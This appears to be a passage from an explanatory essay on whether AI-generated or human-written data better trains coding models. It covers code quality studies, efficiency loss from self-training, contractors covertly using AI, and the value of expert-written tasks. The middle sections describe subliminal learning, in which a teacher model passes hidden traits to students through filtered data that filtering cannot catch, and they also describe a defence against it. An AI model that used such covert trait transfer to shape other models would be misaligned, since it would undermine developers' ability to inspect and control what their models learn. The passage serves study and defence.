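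Results conflict on whether people or models write tidier code. Paul and colleagues found more code smells in models' solutions than in people's. But in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), SonarQube flagged human solutions to competition problems more often than models' solutions. It found no vulnerabilities in any of the code, so the comparison doesn't show whose code is more secure.

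### Correct but slow

Suppose a task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a given total. A simple program tries every pair, about 5 billion of them for a list of 100,000 numbers. A faster program goes through the list once and stores the numbers it has seen, but both programs pass a test with ten numbers.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, found that training a model on its own passing code can lead it to write slower code. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve a set of problems, kept the fastest correct solution to each, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. On Mercury, a benchmark of hard problems, the share of problems it solved rose from 77.2% to 83.2%, but its efficiency score fell from 74.8 to 66.4. On the easier EvalPerf benchmark, efficiency hardly changed.

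Feng and colleagues offer a plausible explanation that they did not test directly. The model solved 81% of the easier training problems but only 63% of the harder ones, and its few correct answers to hard problems were often brute-force solutions. Choosing the fastest correct solution doesn't help if all the correct solutions are slow. They didn't train a model on human solutions to the same problems, so the experiment doesn't show that human-written code would have avoided this problem.

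The loss was also reversible. The researchers first trained the model to prefer correct solutions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing programs more if they ran faster. The resulting model solved 90.8% of the Mercury problems, with an efficiency score of 79.0.

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

A teacher model can also pass on traits that aren't visible in its examples. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning. Cloud's team gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write number sequences. A student model trained on the filtered sequences also came to prefer owls. Code and written reasoning could transmit traits too.

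Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains the effect, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If the student and teacher start with the same parameters, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. This holds whatever the output is about, so filtering out mentions of owls can't prevent the transfer. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary sentences carried its preference even when the sentences contradicted it.

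A teacher model's trait can pass through several generations of students. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten students, each on number sequences generated by the model before it. The original teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals, the first student in 56% and the tenth in 21%. Those rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers had selected because more of the teacher's output survived filtering.

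Subliminal learning often fails, though. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. But Vo and colleagues cite one study in which ordinary text did transmit a trait between different kinds of model, so using a different starting model does not always prevent transfer.

The effect also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model, but not when training all of the model's parameters. Even with LoRA, the effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when the system prompt matched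 the one used in training, but in 13% when the prompt was empty. The model's original rate was 9%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

Training a new model on code from the company's own older version is riskier than training it on code from a competitor's model, because the two versions may share a starting point. Replacing human raters with a model could create a similar risk. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait could pass to a model through an AI judge's scores, though often it did not, and detected no transfer when the judge ran on a different model.

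Most of these experiments used animal preferences, so they provide little evidence about bugs or insecure habits. In any case, a teacher model's bugs reach the student model through the code itself, where a reviewer has a chance of finding them.

Egan and colleagues developed a defence that doesn't require knowing the trait. They fine-tune copies of one model on several different datasets from the same teacher. The skills in each dataset change the parameters by differing amounts, while the trait changes them in much the same way each time, so the method removes the most consistent change. It suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

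### Contractors who use AI

Some data that companies buy as human work comes from models. In September 2026, Cox reported in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI. One contractor said that people did this "all the time" and that many had been caught. According to an internal document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand people.

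The rules bar contractors from using AI and reviewers from using AI-detection software, because the software is unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

Cox gives no measured rate of AI use and doesn't mention coding work. The signs the reviewers look for are mostly about prose, and would probably be less useful for short programs, which follow fixed conventions whoever writes them.

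Undisclosed use of AI makes contractors' errors less independent. Suppose 10% of contractors would paste the username into the query on their own, but half of all contractors ask the same chatbot, which always does so. The share of insecure demonstrations then rises to 55%, and a model trained on them would write the insecure version every time at temperature 0, repeating one chatbot's mistake even though the company paid for human-written code.

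Code quality may also change. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers who used a language model wrote code that worked better but was longer and scored lower for maintainability (76 versus 86).

A different contractor told Cox that they chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices reverse about half of a rater's labels, so if 10% of raters chose at random, about 5% of all labels would be wrong. Preference training still works with that much scattered error, and a company can find such raters by planting comparisons with an obvious answer.

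### Work that still seems to need people

Models can already write short solutions, plant realistic bugs and describe issues well enough for training. There is a stronger case for using people to decide what software should do and to supply difficult tasks from real work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model's ability to construct its own training tasks as "far from perfect". Its developers took many of their coding tasks from employees' and outside partners' sessions with a coding agent, keeping those that were complex or that the model handled badly.

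Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks that experts had written from scratch. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects. The experts had listed each requirement separately, including what had to stay unchanged, and linked it to at least one check. The synthetic tasks in *FrogNano* had far less complete coverage, though the two projects measured it differently.

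Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which supplied the tasks and sells such data. Their results show that expert-written tasks can still improve a strong model. They didn't train a second copy of the model on synthetic tasks, so the results don't show whether a model could have written equally good ones. *FrogNano* shows that synthetic tasks can greatly improve a small model, but its tasks were built from human-written software and its existing tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found recent projects mixing real and synthetic tasks instead of relying on synthetic ones alone.

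People also remain the most obvious source of answers that don't depend on the teacher model. If the teacher and every model that checks its work miss the same kind of error, generating more data won't reveal it. A security specialist who reads a few hundred of the teacher's database functions could find a username pasted into a query, an error that affects a million examples. For routine code, this kind of review is probably a better use of a company's money than paying thousands of programmers to write the functions by hand.
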